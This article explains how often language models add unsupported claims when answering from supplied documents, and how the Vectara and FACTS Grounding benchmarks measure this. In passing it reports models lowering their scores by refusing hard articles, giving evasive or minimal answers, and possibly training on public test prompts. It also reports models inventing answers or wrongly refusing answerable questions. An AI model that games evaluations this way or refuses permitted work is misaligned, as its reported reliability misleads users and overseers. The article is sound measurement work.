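# How often language models add unsupported claims when answering from supplied documents

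## Unsupported claims in answers drawn from a document

A large language model writes text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. People often give one a document, such as a contract or a news article, and ask for a summary or the answer to a question. In many search and customer-service tools, software finds passages relevant to a query and passes them to the model to use in its answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Most of what the model writes is in the document, but it sometimes changes a figure or adds a cause that the document never gave. Since 2023, several public benchmarks have measured how often this happens.

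Researchers call unsupported claims of this kind hallucinations, and they use the same word for false statements a model makes without a document. OpenAI's 2023 safety report, the *GPT-4 System Card*, names the two senses separately. In a closed-domain hallucination, a model told to use only the information in a given context makes up information that was not there. OpenAI's example is a summary that includes something absent from the article. In an open-domain hallucination, the model confidently gives false information about the world without reference to any particular input, such as the wrong name for a bridge's designer. On OpenAI's internal tests, the release version of GPT-4 scored 29 percentage points above the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding closed-domain hallucinations and 19 points above it at avoiding open-domain ones, so improvement on one is a poor guide to how much the other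 improves.

The closed-domain sense of "hallucination" is the older one. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces the word to 2019 research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Researchers on summarisation then used it for any part of a summary that the source does not support. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used "closed-domain" for tasks such as summarisation, where the output should contain only information from the input. Other papers, such as *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026), distinguish faithfulness (agreement with a specific source) from factuality (agreement with world knowledge). In these terms, a closed-domain hallucination is a failure of faithfulness.

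### Three kinds of unsupported claim

Take an invented news item of five sentences:

> A public library in Lisbon reopened on Monday after eleven months of repairs. The city council paid the full cost of 2.4 million euros. Builders replaced the roof and put in a lift to the second floor. The children's room stays closed until June. Marta Reis, the head librarian, expects about 900 visitors a day.

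Suppose that a model returns this summary:

> A library in the Portuguese capital will reopen in June after almost a year of repairs. The city council paid 2.4 million euros for the work. Builders put in a lift and replaced the roof, which a storm had damaged.

The document supports much of the answer. "Almost a year" is a fair paraphrase of eleven months, and *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) does not count paraphrases, or anything a reader can infer from the document, as hallucinations. The document does not support three other details in the answer.

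The reopening date is an intrinsic hallucination, a claim that contradicts the document. The library reopened on Monday, and the children's room follows in June. Maynez and colleagues attribute errors like this to the model wrongly combining material from the source. One of their test articles was about Zac Goldsmith, the Conservative candidate for mayor of London, whose likely main rival was Labour's Sadiq Khan. One system's summary called Khan a "former London mayor". The article mentioned both Khan and the office, but nothing in it indicated that he had held the post.

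The mention of a storm is an extrinsic hallucination, an addition that is false or that nobody can check. The news item gives no reason for the roof work, so it neither confirms nor rules out a storm. In the Goldsmith case, a different system changed the candidate's first name to "Nigel", which appears nowhere in the article.

The remaining addition is "the Portuguese capital", which is true of Lisbon but does not appear in the news item. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a collection of model-written summaries with human labels, calls such an addition benign, meaning that it is clearly a hallucination, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, and a reader finds it acceptable or even welcome.

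Papers define "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" errors differently. Maynez and colleagues called every addition extrinsic, whether true or false, and called the true ones "factual hallucinations". In their example, the Goldsmith article did not give the year of the election, but one system correctly supplied 2016, as did the BBC journalist who wrote the article's one-sentence summary. Bao and colleagues reserve "extrinsic" for additions that are not factual. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) applies the terms to whole benchmarks and classes tests on supplied documents as "intrinsic". Percentages of "extrinsic" errors from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking the definitions.

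### Support and truth as separate measures

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) puts the matter in logical notation. Let R be the reference document and c a specific factual claim, such as a date, a name or a number. Write R ⊨ c when the document entails the claim, that is, when the claim must hold if everything in the document does. Every claim then falls under one of three headings:

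- R ⊨ c: the document supports the claim.
- R ⊨ ¬c: the document entails the opposite, and the claim is an intrinsic hallucination.
- Neither: the claim is an addition, on which the document is silent.

Whether the document supports c does not depend on whether c is true. Truth determines whether an unsupported addition is benign. A labeller who checks for support marks "the Portuguese capital" as an error, which a labeller who checks for truth would consider a false alarm.

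The two measures also give different results when the document itself is wrong. Bao and colleagues imagine a passage in which water has a smell. The claim that water is odourless is then a hallucination, even though it is true. Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from documents, demonstrates its detection model with the premise that the capital of France is Berlin, and the model flags "Paris" as unsupported. A summary that repeated "Berlin" would be fully grounded, meaning that the document supports every factual claim in it, but it would misinform anyone who took it as a statement about France.

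The gap between the number of unsupported additions and the number of false ones depends on how much the model learned in training. The two numbers were close in a 2020 study by Maynez and colleagues. Three trained annotators marked every unsupported span in summaries of 500 BBC articles, each of which had four one-sentence summaries from automatic systems and one from the journalist. More than 70% of the summaries contained a hallucination. Most of the hallucinations were additions, and over 90% of the additions were wrong. But the systems first trained on large amounts of general text had the highest share of true additions, which suggests that the gap should widen as models learn more and add more true details, such as "the Portuguese capital".

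Maynez and colleagues thought that adding true information missing from the source was acceptable if it made for a better summary, though they acknowledged that the field had no consensus on this. Their view is reasonable, since a good sports report includes background that the match record lacks, and a summary for a particular audience often needs some explanation. The argument for counting such additions as errors is that some readers want only what the document says. Someone who asks what a contract provides is not helped by a correct remark about what such contracts usually provide, and cannot tell which of the two the answer contains without rereading the contract. An addition may also be true in general but wrong for the case at hand.

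Benchmarks avoid this argument by telling the model to use only the supplied document. Vectara, which ranks models by how often their summaries contain unsupported claims, tells each model to summarise "using only the information in the given passage" and not to use its internal knowledge. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, a Google benchmark of requests about documents, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) attach a similar instruction to every request, and they want the model to set aside outside knowledge even when it conflicts with the document. OpenAI's human raters followed a comparable rule in the final evaluations run by Ouyang and colleagues, where a summary counted as truthful only if it used only information from the input. When a model has been given such an instruction, its answer should be judged by whether the document supports it, and adding a true claim from elsewhere fails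 to do what the user asked.

Vectara's prompt also contains the words "Do not infer", which can make the standard for what a summary may include even stricter. A reader can infer from the library item that children will have to wait for their room although the building is open. Maynez and colleagues would accept that sentence in a summary because it follows from the document, but a model that followed Vectara's prompt literally would leave it out.

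The three kinds of error are not equally serious. A family that reads "will reopen in June" stays at home for no reason, while "the Portuguese capital" harms nobody. A benchmark that reports a single rate of unsupported claims counts both errors equally.

### From documents to a rate

The benchmarks differ in size, difficulty and purpose, but all of them follow the same four steps.

1. Choose documents. These may be short news items or long technical manuals, and the choice does much to determine how hard the test is.
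2. Prompt the model. Each document goes to the model with a request, such as a summary or an answer to a question, and usually with an instruction to rely on the document alone.
3. Judge the response. Someone or something compares the response with the document and decides whether it is grounded. People can do this, as in the BBC study. Because reading thousands of responses is slow and expensive, most leaderboards use a judge model instead, either a small classifier that its developers trained for the purpose or a general language model with a prompt that describes the task.
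4. Compute a rate. The usual figure is the hallucination rate, the share of responses that contain at least one unsupported claim. Some benchmarks report the opposite, the share that are fully grounded.

The last step, calculating the rate, involves choices that can change the result a good deal. One is how to count responses in which the model declines the task. Suppose a model receives 100 articles, declines to summarise 10 of them, and puts an unsupported claim into 9 of the other 90 summaries. Vectara computes its hallucination rate only over the articles that the model summarised, so the rate is 9 out of 90, or 10%. It also publishes an answer rate, here 90%, because a model could otherwise lower its hallucination rate by refusing difficult articles. Jacovi and colleagues treat a response that does not address the user's request as inaccurate, so by their rule the same model fails on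 19 of the 100 articles, or 19%.

Results also depend on whether errors are counted by response or by claim. If one unsupported claim is enough to make a response count, the library summary with its three errors counts the same as a summary whose only unsupported claim is "the Portuguese capital". Counting by response also puts longer responses at a disadvantage. If each claim had an independent 1% chance of being unsupported, a response with 5 claims would contain at least one unsupported claim about 5% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵), and a response with 20 claims about 18% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰). Real errors are hardly independent, but the effect is clearly in the same direction, so a model can move up or down a ranking because it writes less or more, even if each claim is just as reliable.

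### Training on human feedback

Developers usually train a chat model in two stages. The model first learns to predict the next word on a very large body of text, mostly from the internet. Developers then use people's judgements of its outputs to shape what it produces, a stage called feedback training, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang and colleagues described a three-step version of this stage. First, 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and OpenAI trained its model GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine outputs for the same prompt, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts which output the raters would prefer. Finally, an algorithm repeatedly adjusted the language model so that its outputs earned higher scores from the reward model. The language model thus learns to produce what raters like, to the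 extent that the reward model predicts their preferences correctly. This training makes unsupported claims less common only if raters notice them and mark the output down, or if something else that raters reward happens to discourage them.

In document tasks, raters have the evidence that would expose an unsupported claim in front of them. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors, for example, saw the request and its article next to the model's output, while raters of open-domain answers have to know the fact already or look it up. So if unsupported claims survive feedback training on document tasks, the familiar explanation that raters reward falsehoods they have no way to spot doesn't explain them.

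## The Vectara leaderboard for document summaries

The best-known public measurement of unsupported claims is Vectara's leaderboard, which scores many models on their summaries of the same articles. The original board, from late 2023, used short passages, mostly news. In November 2025 Vectara replaced it with a larger board with longer, harder articles. Vectara evaluates the summaries on both boards with its own classifier, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM).

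### The original board

Vectara started with 1,000 short documents. Most came from a research collection of CNN and Daily Mail articles, according to Vectara's November 2023 project page, *Hallucination Leaderboard*. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) also lists BBC News and Wikipedia as sources and gives a median length of about 217 words. A quarter of the documents had roughly 42 words or fewer.

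Vectara instructed each model to act as a chat bot that had to stick to the passage, and to write a concise summary of the passage's core information. It set each model's temperature to 0, which makes the model pick the most probable next token at every step and keeps random variation between runs small. HHEM then compared each summary with its passage.

Vectara said it used a classifier instead of human readers because human labels would be out of date as soon as a developer released another model, whereas anyone can rerun the classifier. It also argued that detecting unsupported claims is much easier than building a model that never makes them, and that a classifier can replace human readers if its ratings correlate highly with theirs. The leaderboard's reliability therefore depends on how closely HHEM's results match human judgments.

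The November 2023 table listed 12 models, from GPT-4 at 3.0% to Google's Palm-Chat at 27.2%. By August 2025 the lowest rate was 0.6% and the highest 29.9%, according to Ecosyste.ms' *hallucination-leaderboard*, a copy of the project page. According to the page, each rate was based on 831 documents, so the top two models' rates of 0.6% and 0.7% meant 5 and 6 faulty summaries. Vectara gave this clustering at the top as a reason for building a new leaderboard.

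### How HHEM scores a summary

HHEM compares a summary with its source text and returns a score between 0 (unsupported by the source) and 1 (supported). Vectara counts a summary as hallucinated if it scores below 0.5, so a summary at 0.49 raises a model's published hallucination rate as much as one at 0.01.

Vectara's *HHEM 2.1*, a post announcing one of the later versions, gives an example based on a short passage about the film *Boyhood*. The passage describes a boy growing up in Texas with divorced parents. The summary repeats this but also names the film's director and two writers, none of whom the passage mentions. HHEM-1.0 gave the summary 0.98, a clear pass, while HHEM-2.1 gave it 0.26, a fail.

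A change of judge can therefore change a model's hallucination rate even if its summaries stay the same. Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, has the same average summary length (87.5 words) and answer rate (99.3%) in the tables of November 2023 and August 2025, so Vectara almost certainly scored the same summaries twice. Its hallucination rate rose from 8.5% under the first HHEM to 17.4% under HHEM-2.1. GPT-4's summary length and answer rate also match across the two tables, but its hallucination rate fell from 3.0% to 1.8%. Reading the tables as a record of progress would make Claude 2 seem to have become twice as unreliable.

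Vectara made new versions of HHEM partly to handle longer texts. HHEM-1.0 could handle only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), or very roughly 400 English words, for the source and summary together. A quarter of the original passages had about 424 words or more, so HHEM-1.0 could not process all of them in full. Vectara re-ranked the models with HHEM-2.1, which it said could evaluate up to 4,096 tokens.

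Sources differ on which version came next. Tamber and colleagues, several of whom worked at Vectara, wrote in May 2025 that the leaderboard used HHEM-2.1-Open, which anyone can download. In August 2025, the project page instead named the commercial HHEM-2.1. The difference matters because the open and commercial models can give different verdicts on the same summary. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection*, which compares the two product lines, names the commercial HHEM-2.3 as the leaderboard's judge and says it catches far more unsupported claims than HHEM-2.1-Open. HHEM-2.3 was still in use in May 2026, according to *hallucination-leaderboard*, a summary of the project by the software agency DEV.co.

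### The replacement board

The new board has 7,731 articles, each up to 32,000 tokens long. Vectara classes 3,792 as low complexity and 3,939 as high. Its low-complexity example is a first-person news feature about panic attacks, and its high-complexity example is a passage from a media processor's reference manual that explains what the chip's 16 boot pins control during start-up. Pins 4 to 0 set the order in which the chip tries its boot modes, while pins 15 to 11 control the width of a data bus and some related settings. A summary that swapped these two ranges would read as smoothly as a correct one, and readers would notice the error only if they checked the manual.

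The larger number of articles also makes the rates more precise. If a model's true rate is 3%, the margin of error from the random choice of documents is about 1.2 percentage points either way with 831 documents, and about 0.4 points with 7,731. These margins are calculated as if the judge's verdicts were correct, and adding articles doesn't correct for a judge that consistently errs in one direction.

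Vectara rewrote the prompt as well. It asks for a concise, factual summary under four rules:

1. Use only the information in the passage, without inferring anything or drawing on internal knowledge.
2. Output the summary alone, with no preamble or explanation.
3. Keep the summary to 20 percent of the article's length at most.
4. Write in the same tone as the article.

If a model cannot summarise a text because the content is missing, unreadable, irrelevant or insufficient, it must reply with a fixed sentence saying so.

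The third rule limits the summary's length in proportion to the article's. According to DEV.co, the articles run from 50 to about 24,000 words, so the limit ranges from 10 to about 4,800 words. The rule sets no minimum, and the new prompt no longer asks the model to cover the core information, so a model can pass by summarizing a long report in two safe sentences. Vectara publishes each model's average summary length, which would reveal extreme cases, but the hallucination rate doesn't measure what a summary leaves out.

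A model can also score well by copying. On the original project page, Vectara acknowledged that a program that only pasted sentences from the source would have no hallucinations, and said that summary quality needed a separate test. The 20 percent limit stops a model from pasting in a whole article, but the model can still copy a few sentences.

Rates on the new board are much higher. At its launch, the lowest was 3.3%, for Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, while Google's new flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, had 13.6%. Flash-Lite's rate rose only slightly from 2.9% on the old board, whereas GPT-5's went from 1.4% at its high reasoning setting to more than 10%. Vectara changed the articles, the prompt, the treatment of refusals and apparently the version of HHEM all at once, so the effects of these changes can't be separated by comparing the two boards. A higher rate on the new board is not evidence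 that a model got worse.

### Refusals

On the original board, Vectara computed every model's rate on the same 831 documents. It started with 1,000 and dropped any that even one model refused to summarize, often because a trigger word set off a content filter. According to Tamber and colleagues, Vectara treated replies of five words or fewer as refusals.

This rule kept the comparison fair, since no model could improve its score by avoiding a difficult text, but it also meant that one cautious model could reduce the set of documents used to score all the others. In November 2023, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo tied at 3.0% on the shared documents. Both had summarised all 1,000 documents, and on that full set Turbo did about 0.3 points worse. The rule is also hard to keep as a leaderboard grows, because each new model can shrink the shared set further.

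The new board, by contrast, scores each model only on the articles it summarised. In Vectara's table of March 2026, Microsoft's Phi-4 has a hallucination rate of 3.7%, close to the best at launch, but it answered only 80.7% of the time. Out of 7,731 articles, it therefore produced about 6,240 summaries, about 230 of which contained hallucinations, and refused nearly 1,500 times. If Phi-4 had summarised the articles it refused and hallucinated in one in five of those summaries, its overall rate would have been about 6.8%. If Vectara counted every refusal as a failure, the rate would be about 22%.

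Neither alternative is obviously right. The prompt gives models the option to refuse when a text is unreadable or has too little content, and refusing is better than inventing a summary. But other models summarised far more of the same articles, and on the old board Phi-4 had an answer rate of 100% and a hallucination rate of 4.7%. Its hallucination rate fell on the new board even though Vectara had made it harder, which suggests that the refusals removed many of the articles it would have got wrong.

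Vectara's launch charts included only models with answer rates of at least 95%. Skipped articles could therefore add at most about five percentage points to a model's hallucination rate. That is still more than the gap between many adjacent models in a ranking, so the hallucination rate and answer rate are best read together.

### The effect of summary length

Vectara counts errors per summary rather than per claim, so a model's rate also depends on how much it writes. If each claim has an independent 0.5% chance of error, 4.9% of summaries with 10 claims will contain at least one error, compared with 18.2% of summaries with 40 claims.

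The calculation can also be reversed to estimate the chance of error per claim. A rate of 3.3% on summaries of 10 claims implies a 0.34% chance of error per claim, and a rate of 13.6% on summaries of 40 claims implies 0.36%. Two models could therefore have rates as different as those of Flash-Lite and Gemini 3 Pro at launch and be almost equally reliable per claim, if one model's summaries contained four times as many claims as the other's.

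The effect is weaker when errors cluster in the same summaries. At 0.5% per claim, 100 summaries of 40 claims contain 20 unsupported claims on average. If the errors are independent, about 18 summaries contain at least one. If errors always came in pairs within a summary, because one misreading led to a second, at most 10 summaries would contain any.

Length does not explain the large gaps between weak and strong models either. In August 2025, Google's old Flan-T5-large averaged 21 words per summary and had a hallucination rate of 18.3%, while GPT-5 at its high setting averaged 96 words and had a rate of 1.4%. Length matters most when comparing models of similar quality, which are the ones ranked next to each other on a leaderboard.

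### Findings on length, complexity and subject

Vectara sorted the new articles into ten groups by length and found that the hallucination rate generally rises as articles get longer. Models may lose track of long texts, but longer summaries could also explain the rise. The 20 percent rule allows a 200-word summary of a 1,000-word article and a 2,000-word summary of a 10,000-word one. If models use the extra room, their summaries contain more claims, and the rate would rise even if each claim were just as reliable. Measuring errors per claim, or fixing one summary length for all articles, would separate the two explanations.

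Models consistently had higher rates of unsupported claims on high-complexity articles than on low-complexity ones. This may be because complex articles contain more details that a summary has to get exactly right. Almost every phrase in the manual is a pin number, a register name or a condition, and a paraphrase can easily get one of them wrong, whereas a summary of the panic-attack feature can omit most of the detail and still be true.

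The articles come from ten fields, including law, medicine, finance, sports and technology, which Vectara chose partly as a stress test for regulated industries. The hardest subjects vary by model, but on average Vectara found consistent differences between fields. Some of these may reflect the kind of document more than the subject, because legal and technical texts tend to be longer and denser than sports reports. Either way, a model's overall rate is an average over very different documents, so a firm that works only with contracts may see a different rate.

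### Private data and commercial interests

Vectara does not publish the new articles. According to DEV.co, this is to prevent overfitting, since developers could train or tune a model on the test articles and earn a low rate that would not carry over to other documents. For the original board, Vectara released the generated summaries with their source texts, so anyone could look up a summary that HHEM had marked as unsupported and check it against the source. Nobody outside the company can do this for the new board, and HHEM-2.3 is a commercial product. Outsiders can run HHEM-2.1-Open on other documents, but this does not check HHEM-2.3's results on the new articles.

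Vectara also has a financial interest in the subject. It sells access to HHEM and the Vectara Hallucination Corrector, and high hallucination rates on the board help sell both. Its announcement of the new board ends by recommending them to readers whose applications hallucinate. Vectara has also entered its own model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, which ranked fifth in August 2025 with a hallucination rate of 0.9%, as judged by Vectara's classifier.

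Users of Vectara's current leaderboard have to trust the company for each verdict, because the data are private and the judge is commercial. This is not evidence that Vectara has skewed the results, and its staff have published criticism of their own tool, HHEM. Tamber and colleagues reported that HHEM, like its rivals, often disagrees with human labels, and they proposed a different judge.

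## FACTS Grounding and requests about long documents

Vectara's leaderboard tests models only on summarizing articles, and a model can do well by keeping to the safest parts of each article. In December 2024, Google DeepMind released FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that tests models on many kinds of requests about a document and also fails answers that don't properly address the request. A second version, released in December 2025, uses the same prompts but different judge models.

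### The prompts

The benchmark has 1,719 examples. Each consists of a document from the web, a user's request, and a system instruction that tells the model to rely on the document alone. Third-party raters wrote the requests and instructions, and Jacovi and colleagues, who built the benchmark, checked every example by hand. They published 860 examples and kept 859 private so that developers could not train their models on the whole test.

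The examples cover five fields. Google DeepMind's launch announcement, *FACTS Grounding* (2024), gives the shares as 29.0% medical, 22.3% legal, 19.2% internet and technology, 18.1% financial, and 11.4% retail and products. The longest documents have 32,000 tokens (roughly 20,000 words), but the mean is only 2,500 tokens (about 1,600 words at the same ratio), so documents near the limit must be rare.

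Jacovi and colleagues left out requests that call for creative writing, expert knowledge, or mathematical or logical reasoning, as well as requests to analyse the text itself, such as its tone or its author's intent. Google DeepMind says such tasks might require more advanced reasoning in addition to grounding. Leaving them out makes failures easier to interpret, because a wrong total could come from bad arithmetic instead of an invented figure. But people who work with financial reports and contracts often need to add up figures or work out how two clauses interact, and a good score on this benchmark is weak evidence that a model can do either reliably.

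### Requests compared with summaries

Fact-finding makes up 31.6% of the requests, and finding and summarising information makes up another 29.7%. The rest include explanations, comparisons, lists of pros and cons, and several kinds of summary.

A model has much less freedom to leave out difficult details when it answers a specific request than when it writes a summary. One of the published documents describes how different US appeals courts decide whether a defendant complied with state marijuana laws, and the request is "What did the first circuit conclude?" A summary could safely report that the courts take different approaches, but an answer to this question has to give the First Circuit's conclusion. If the model gives another court's conclusion instead, it contradicts the document, even if it copied every phrase from the text.

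Another request concerns a French hospital's study comparing pregnancies in women aged 40 and over with those in women aged 25 to 35. The user wants the outcomes for each of three kinds of complication. The model has to match every figure with the right age group and complication, whereas in a general summary it could report only that the older group faced higher risks.

Formatting instructions can also lead a model to add unsupported claims. One request pairs a document of about 900 tokens on economic systems with the question "which famous economists are mentioned?" and a system instruction to write sections with headings and exactly three bullet points each. If the document has only a sentence about an economist, the model must spread that sentence over three bullet points or fill them with facts it learned in training. Vectara's prompt sets no minimum length, so a model doesn't need to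 add facts to fill space.

One advantage of testing with summaries is that they draw on the whole document, whereas a narrow question tests only how the model handles the passages that answer it.

### One example, from instruction to verdict

One of the simpler examples uses a document of about 1,600 tokens that gives college students tips on saving money, with sections on topics such as food, clothing and transport. The system instruction is to use a formal tone, avoid external sources, and avoid jargon that the document does not explain. The user asks, "What are some tips on saving money?" The launch announcement presents a summary of the document's tips as an example of a grounded response.

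To reach that verdict, a judge model has to check the response sentence by sentence. Jacovi and colleagues tested seven sets of judging instructions and chose the best for each judge. The set they chose for Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o contains a miniature example, in which the whole document is "Apples are red fruits. Bananas are yellow fruits." The judge should label a four-sentence response as follows:

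| Sentence in the response | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Apples are red. | Supported | The document states it. |
| Bananas are green. | Contradictory | The document gives their colour as yellow. |
| Bananas are cheaper than apples. | Unsupported | The document does not mention prices. |
| Enjoy your fruit! | No support needed | It makes no factual claim. |

Either of the two middle sentences alone would fail the whole response. An answer with ten tips from the student guide and one sensible tip from elsewhere would also fail.

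Under the judging instructions, the judge must be strict but may use world knowledge that is "truly trivial". Judges might therefore disagree about whether to accept "the Portuguese capital" as a description of Lisbon. Jacovi and colleagues also count a claim as grounded if the user's request supports it, so a model can safely repeat what the user said.

### Calculating the score

The first version turns these verdicts into a score in five steps:

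1. The model under test responds to all 1,719 prompts.
2. Three judge models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) each label every response as accurate or inaccurate. A single informative claim without support makes the response inaccurate.
3. The same three models separately check whether the response addresses the request. If all three find major problems, the response counts as inaccurate, however well grounded it is.
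4. Each judge's score is the percentage of responses that remain accurate after this check.
5. The final score is the average across the three judges and the public and private halves.

Suppose the judges label 90, 80 and 85 responses out of 100 as accurate, for an average of 85%. If they then agree that four responses they had all labeled accurate were evasive, their scores fall to 86, 76 and 81, and the average to 81%.

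Because the score averages the three judges' verdicts, a response that two of them accept adds two-thirds as much as one that all three accept. Subtracting the score from 100 therefore doesn't give a hallucination rate comparable with Vectara's, and the result also counts evasive answers.

### The filter for evasive answers

Without the check in step 3, a model could raise its score by saying very little. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The evasive answer is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The company's financial report supports that sentence, so it would pass a check for grounding alone, but it tells the user almost nothing beyond what was in the question.

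To catch such answers, each judge lists the instructions in the request, ranks them by importance, and checks whether the response follows them, using another response as a baseline. It then reports no issues, minor issues or major issues. The judges see the request but not the document, because this setup matched human labels better in a trial. A judge can easily detect that an answer about revenue gives no reasons, but it would have more trouble with an answer that gives two minor reasons and omits the main one, since only the document would show the omission.

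The filter is lenient because it removes a response only when all three judges agree. Jacovi and colleagues wanted to remove the worst responses while keeping the benchmark focused on grounding. If each judge independently caught 60% of evasive answers, all three would agree on only about 22% of them (0.6³). Real judges probably tend to catch the same bad answers, so the filter should miss fewer than this estimate implies, but it can never catch more than the least sensitive judge does.

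Jacovi and colleagues report that the filter lowers scores by 1 to 5 percentage points, although the average scores in their results fell by only 0.4 to 2.9 points. The four highest-scoring models lost 2.0 to 2.9 points each, and the other five lost 1.2 or less. Slightly more of the leaders' initial scores therefore came from answers that did not do what the user asked. The filter also reversed the order of the top two models, both from Google.

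Short answers that pass the filter keep the advantage they have whenever a benchmark counts errors by response.

### The second version

In December 2025 Google made FACTS Grounding one of a group of four benchmarks, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025). The other three test answers from memory, answers from web search, and answers about images. Google DeepMind's list of its tests, *Evals*, describes the new grounding benchmark as a replacement for the original.

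The new version of FACTS Grounding uses the same prompts as the original, according to Cheng and colleagues, although Google DeepMind's announcement, *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), calls it "extended". Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 replaced the three original judges, with slightly different instructions, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

Evasive answers still count as inaccurate, and the same two judges look for them. Cheng and colleagues do not specify whether both judges must agree to disqualify a response. If either judge could disqualify a response alone, the rule would be much stricter than the original.

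### Google's roles

Google designed the benchmark, supplies one of the judges, and enters its own models. When the first version launched, Google's models took the top three of nine places. OpenAI and Anthropic also had a conflict of interest, because their models were among both the judges and the models tested.

Using judges from several companies reduces the bias of models toward their own outputs but does not remove it. Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. In the first version, every company with a model in the test also had a judge, so the advantages would have roughly cancelled out if the bias extended to related models. The second version ranks models from Anthropic and xAI, the maker of Grok, but has no judge from either company. If the new judges had a bias of similar size, it could give models from Google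 and OpenAI an advantage of one or two points.

Google's models do not always rank first on the grounding test. The Aggregate Digest's newsletter, *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), listed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the leader in March 2026. Outsiders can also check part of Google's work, which they cannot do with Vectara's current board. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding 1.0 Public Examples* contains half the prompts and the original judging instructions, so anyone can repeat that half of the test while the judge models remain available. For the private half, users have to trust Kaggle, a data-science platform that keeps those examples and runs the official tests but is not independent, because Google owns it.

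### Documents in the training data

The documents come from the web, so models may have seen them in training. This contamination can make a test too easy. Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge the possibility but defend the benchmark on three grounds: the novelty of the requests, the skill the benchmark measures, and fairness between models.

"The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard" points out that even if the documents were familiar, the requests and system instructions were new, and that people often ask new questions about documents a model has already seen. This was a good argument at launch, because no model could have memorised an answer to a question that nobody had published. It became weaker when Google released half the prompts in December 2024 and reused them for the second version a year later. The training data for models built in between could have included those prompts, and a developer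 could have practised on them using the published judging instructions.

A model that does much better on the public prompts than on the private ones has probably benefited from earlier exposure to the public ones. But Cheng and colleagues' results table gives only the average of the two scores, which would hide such a gap.

Jacovi and colleagues also argue that grounding is a separate skill, which the first stage of training does not optimise. That stage trains a model to predict plausible text, whereas the benchmark tests whether the model's answers stay within the document. The score can still depend on what the model has memorised. If a model has memorised an article and answers a question about it correctly from memory, the article supports every claim and the judge passes the response. The score would then overstate how well the model handles documents that were not in its training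 data, such as a company's private contracts. Memorisation could also lower the score, if the model adds related facts from other sources.

The fairness argument is that all leading models learned from large amounts of web text, so none has a special advantage. This can help justify a ranking, but it does not show that the scores would be the same on unfamiliar documents. The argument also depends on developers having collected much the same pages. This is least likely to be true when older models are compared with newer ones, because only the newer ones could have seen the published prompts.

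When a benchmark uses genuine web pages, it is hard to tell whether a model read an answer in the document or remembered it, because both lead to the same correct answer. Changing a fact in the document reveals the difference, since a model that answers from memory will still give the original fact.

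## Unanswerable questions, false documents and reworded prompts

To make a grounding test harder, researchers may change a fact in the document, ask questions the document doesn't answer, supply passages that contradict each other, or reword a question the model has already answered correctly. These tests can help explain errors as well as count them, because the researcher knows what changed.

### Questions the document does not answer

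The news item about the Lisbon library gives 2.4 million euros as the full cost of the repairs but doesn't break it down. If someone asks how much the council paid for the lift, a grounded response would say that the article doesn't give that figure. A model that answers "2.4 million euros" wrongly presents the total from the article as the cost of the lift.

Lech Mazur's public benchmark of confabulations (invented answers) uses misleading questions of this kind. In February 2025 it had 201 questions, and a person had confirmed that the accompanying texts answered none of them. The texts were recent articles that were not yet in the models' training data, so a model is unlikely to have remembered an answer from elsewhere. The benchmark counts an error when a model answers a question instead of declining. With only 201 questions, a measured error rate of 20% has a margin of error of about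 5.5 percentage points.

A model that declined every question would score perfectly on those 201. Mazur therefore also asks questions whose answers are in the texts, and counts how often a model declines them. Vectara reports an answer rate, and FACTS Grounding filters out evasive answers, for the same reason.

Suppose that two models each receive 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions:

| | False answers to unanswerable questions | Wrongful refusals of answerable questions |
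|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 20 |
| Model B | 20 | 10 |

Each model makes 30 errors, but their error counts would differ in use. If 100 out of 1,000 user questions have no answer in the documents, A gives 10 false answers and wrongly refuses 180 questions, for a total of 190 errors, while B gives 20 false answers and wrongly refuses 90, for a total of 110. If a false answer does c times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, A does less harm overall only if 10c + 180 < 20c + 90, which means c must be greater than 9. A ratio that high is plausible for questions about drug doses but not for questions about a restaurant's opening hours.

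Models from 2024 often failed to abstain even when explicitly told to. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to remove the evidence for the answer from about 2,400 passages, and told the models under test to reply "unknown" if the information was missing. OpenAI's GPT-4o did so 60% of the time and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 62%. Microsoft's Phi-3-medium did so only 7.4% of the time, although it had answered 75.8% of the questions correctly from the original passages. Some of its failures were a matter of phrasing, since its score rose to 25.3% when the scoring also accepted expressions such as "no information". But the looser rule accepted any response containing the word "not", so it may have counted some invented answers as abstentions.

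If the two errors are tested on separate sets of questions, the sets may differ in difficulty. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, avoided this by asking each question twice, once with a passage that contained the answer and once with a nearly identical passage that lacked it. They reported results for 39 open-weight models, which anyone can download. That total counts 12 Qwen models twice, with step-by-step reasoning on and off. In the published averages, 34 of the 39 answered without evidence more often than they declined to answer when they had it (Zhang and colleagues put the number at 35). The best performer answered correctly with the evidence and declined without it on 64% of the pairs.

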